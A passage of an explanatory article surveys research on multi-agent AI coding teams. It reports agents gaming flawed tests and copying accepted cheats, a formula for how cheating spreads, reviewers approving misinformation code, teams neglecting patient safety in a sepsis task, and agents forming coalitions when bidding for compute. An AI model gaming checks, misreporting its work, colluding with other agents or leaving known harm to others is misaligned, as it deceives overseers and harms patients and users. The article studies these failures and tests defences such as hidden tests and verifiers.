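Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves. If a problem invites cheating, a team working on it will have more cheats in its record, and more of its members will be inclined to cheat regardless of what the record contains. Later experiments avoided this difficulty by planting cheats in the record.

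| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, although neither group had seen an accepted cheat. A similar puzzle had appeared in the first round of the team experiment, when 33% of agents cheated with an empty record. Vaid traced that high rate to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when theirs did not.

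Being in a team therefore had little effect by itself. Agents learned what the metric was from the sentence, so the fairer single-agent baseline for Luna is 44%. From that baseline, one accepted cheat still raised cheating by 52 percentage points.

### Learning a method and learning that it is permitted

A colleague's accepted cheat shows an agent how to get past the faulty test and also suggests that cheating is acceptable in the system. Vaid tried to separate these two effects by changing what agents saw. The figures below are all for Luna but come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

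| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A working cheat with no author or label | 20% |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The evidence supports both explanations. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating a lot, even though it didn't describe a method. Agents also often cited a colleague's acceptance in their written reasoning. But permission can't explain why two thirds of agents cheated after reading that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Those agents had a method that worked, while every honest solution failed.

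Vaid also looked for signs that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, internally represented cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 matched the model's internal activity when working alone and 1 matched its activity when told that cheating was allowed, it averaged 0.49 when it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the experiments with labels.

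Agents that had learned to cheat often cheated again. When agents started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore remove most of the carry-over.

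### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could read six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

On the first of two problems, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, but the experiment was too small to show whether the network's shape matters. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

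Seeing honest colleagues fail can also lead agents to cheat. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing a record of six honest colleagues failing, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Presumably, the agents inferred from the failures that honest code wouldn't pass.

### A trained cheater joins the team

All the agents in one of Vaid's teams used the same model. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model that has learned to cheat works with different models. The researchers, most of them at Meta, gave small open models documents describing flaws in a common way of testing code, then trained them by reinforcement learning with tests that had those flaws. Two of the models that learned to cheat then supplied code to 14 other models without this training.

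Each of the other models read three, five or ten of a cheater's passing submissions, all from different tasks, and then solved a new problem. A submission counted as a cheat if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 submissions that met this definition and found that all were real cheats.

The table shows results for the more influential cheater. In the first column, models had read ten of its submissions. The second column covers only cases where a model failed on its first attempt and tried again after seeing the test results. In the third column, the cheater wrote a plan for the model to carry out and could revise the plan after each failure.

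| Model | Copied from code | Cheated after a failed attempt | Cheated when following a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 41% |

Llama 3.3 never copied a cheat from this cheater's code but often carried one out when a planner told it to. GPT-5.5 seemed almost immune until its first attempt failed. Testing a model in only one of these roles could therefore miss most of its cheating.

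Copying also depended on the form of the cheat. This cheater's usual trick looked like ordinary supporting code, while the other cheater's was plainly unrelated to the task. Opus 4.7 copied the unrelated kind only 19% of the time. Models that had only read the documents, or had only gone through the reinforcement learning, passed on almost no cheating.

### The propagation factor

Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains, in which each agent learned from the passing submissions of the one before. Only the first agent received submissions from the original cheater. They derived a formula for whether a few cheats will multiply or die out.

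Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing submissions are cheats. An agent that reads $k$ of them has a chance of about $kx$ of seeing a cheat. If it then cheats with probability $\theta$, it produces about $kx\theta$ cheats per attempt. It also produces about $u$ honest passing submissions per attempt, so the share of cheats it hands on is about $kx\theta/u$. Each step in the chain therefore multiplies the share of cheats by the propagation factor

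$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

Cheats multiply if $R$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose each agent reads five submissions and cheats 10% of the time after seeing one cheat. If agents solve 40% of problems honestly, $R$ is 5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1.25, and a 1% share of cheats grows to about 3% in five steps. If they solve 80%, $R$ is 0.625 and the share falls to about 0.1%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but honest solutions crowd out the cheats when the problems are easier.

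A more capable model may also be better at recognising and reproducing a trick, which raises $\theta$, so it isn't necessarily safer. The formula applies only when the share of cheats is small, and it assumes that agents never cheat without seeing an example. Many of Vaid's agents cheated without seeing one, and when that happens, new cheats keep appearing even if $R$ is below 1.

The measured values of $R$ matched what happened in the chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated $R$ at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheats came with comments justifying them, and below 1 when they did not. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. By the sixth step, ten of Gemini's own submissions led fresh copies of Gemini to cheat 83% of the time, compared with 15% for ten submissions from the original cheater.

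Supplying solutions known to be correct can stop cheating from growing. In the example with an $R$ of 1.25, one supplied solution in every eleven submissions entering the pool is enough. For Gemini on hard problems, the researchers calculated that the share would have to be about 53%. In their tests, cheating grew with no supplied solutions, persisted when they made up 36% of submissions, and declined at 53% and 69%.

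### Which models copy

The two studies seem to rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in opposite orders. Vaid found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and that it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing one. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all.

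The studies tested different versions, however, and copying fell from 85% for Opus 4.7 to 17% for Opus 5. Vaid's instructions also forbade cheating on tasks that honest code couldn't pass, while Hu and colleagues gave the copying models tasks that honest code could pass and instructions that didn't mention cheating. A model that follows explicit rules closely might do well in Vaid's experiments and still copy a colleague's trick when no rule mentions it.

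A model may also fail to copy a trick because it doesn't understand it. That is unlikely to explain Opus 5.5's record, since it identified the faulty test every time. It can't fully explain GPT-5.5's record either, because that model cheated in a quarter of cases after a failed attempt. Neither study supports a general ranking of companies.

### Cheaters who get more of the work

A cheater can affect a team's results even if no other agent copies it. Hu and colleagues had a manager agent assign each task to one of four coders after seeing their past submissions and test results. Several of the models they tried as managers chose the cheater more often than they chose a version of the same model that hadn't learned to cheat. The managers, which weren't cheating themselves, relied on the flawed tests to judge ability, much as users rely on a chatbot leaderboard. If the team shares its code,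 the other coders also have more cheats to read when the cheater gets more tasks.

In another arrangement, the cheater and three honest coders each solved the same problem, and a fifth agent combined their work into a final answer. When an honest coder had also passed the tests, the final answer was a cheat less than 1% of the time. When only the cheater had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheat in 23% or 43% of cases, depending on which cheater took part, while several other models never did. A team is therefore most likely to deliver a cheat on its hardest problems, where it has no honest solution to use.

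### Reviewers who let cheats through or leave them on display

A team can have a separate agent, called a verifier, check each submission before anyone else sees it. If the verifier accepts a share $a_H$ of cheats and a share $a_N$ of other passing work, the propagation factor becomes

$$R \times \frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

With Gemini's $R$ of 3.40, a verifier that accepts 20% of cheats and 90% of other passing work reduces the factor to 0.76, so cheats die out. If it accepts the same 20% of cheats but only 50% of other passing work, the factor is 1.36 and cheats spread. Rejecting good work wastes effort and also removes the honest examples that would have crowded out the cheats.

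In experiments by Hu and colleagues, verifiers blocked most cheats, and some let almost none through. But even the strictest verifiers rejected genuine solutions. Most verifiers accepted more cheats when told that the code had passed its tests, so the flawed metric also misled the agents meant to catch cheating. Asking coders to check their own work reduced cheating in every model, though most models still cheated sometimes.

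Vaid's reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after reading the rejected code. The propagation formula assumes that rejected work never reaches the next agent, whereas Vaid's record kept it visible. Deleting rejected cheats might therefore reduce cheating more than improving the reviewer would, but Vaid left this for future research.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. In a similar experiment, after one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record showed it as accepted. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, cheating was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

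The cheater's own chat message recommending its method had no effect, so agents seem to have given more weight to the system's approval than to another agent's recommendation. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend a final check that doesn't share the flaws of the original tests. These changes would improve the metric for a lone agent too, but they matter more in a team, where other agents can copy a cheat once it has been accepted.

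### Problems outside everyone's job

Teams can also produce less ethical work when no agent cheats. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 software and consulting tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the ethical ones.

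Dividing the work seemed to be part of the reason, because agents with narrow assignments dropped any concern that their instructions didn't mention. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests and approved the code. In one run, a reviewer approved code that promoted misinformation, even though that reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues found no similar gap for the two GPT models they tested, but one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other struggled to work in a team at all.

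*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined the cause more closely. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to decide how to balance them.

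Programs built by teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs the model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. Neither a model's general ability nor its results on one team task predicted how well it would do on another team task.

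Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents in a group leave to others a problem they would have dealt with if they were alone. A coder could finish its own part correctly without ever running the whole program, or could notice that patients were being missed and treat this as somebody else's job. This resembles free riding, although no team reward gave these agents a reason to do it.

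A single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team across all the models. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. That doesn't prove these behaviours caused the gap. The AI model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's final result, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one of the five models.

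The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams directly. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points when they made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any part. A written safety specification raised the share by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did adding reviewers or a group chat.

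### From planted cheats to working teams

These experiments are better evidence of what can happen in a team than of how often it happens. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and chose problems that honest code could never pass. In the live teams, the first cheats were not planted, but they arose on the same kind of problem. Hu and colleagues had to train agents to cheat. Each study covers only programming tasks and a few flaws in the tests.

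None of the four studies measures how often cheating spreads in companies' own coding teams, or how often those teams overlook a problem a single agent would have caught. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents will interact at scale.

Agents that share a computer may also work for different people, which gives them something to compete over. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents with separate tasks bid for time on one machine. The agents were supposed to rely mainly on bids, but those using newer models added their own rules. They promised each other future favours, agreed to take turns and occasionally shut others out. One gave up a better position in the queue to keep an earlier promise.

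Agents running on GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of negotiating rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they couldn't. A standing agreement to take turns resembles bid rotation, in which bidders agree who will win each auction. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether such deals help or harm the group's work. They also suggest that stronger models might form coalitions that cheaper ones can't join, which would put the owners of the cheaper agents at a disadvantage.
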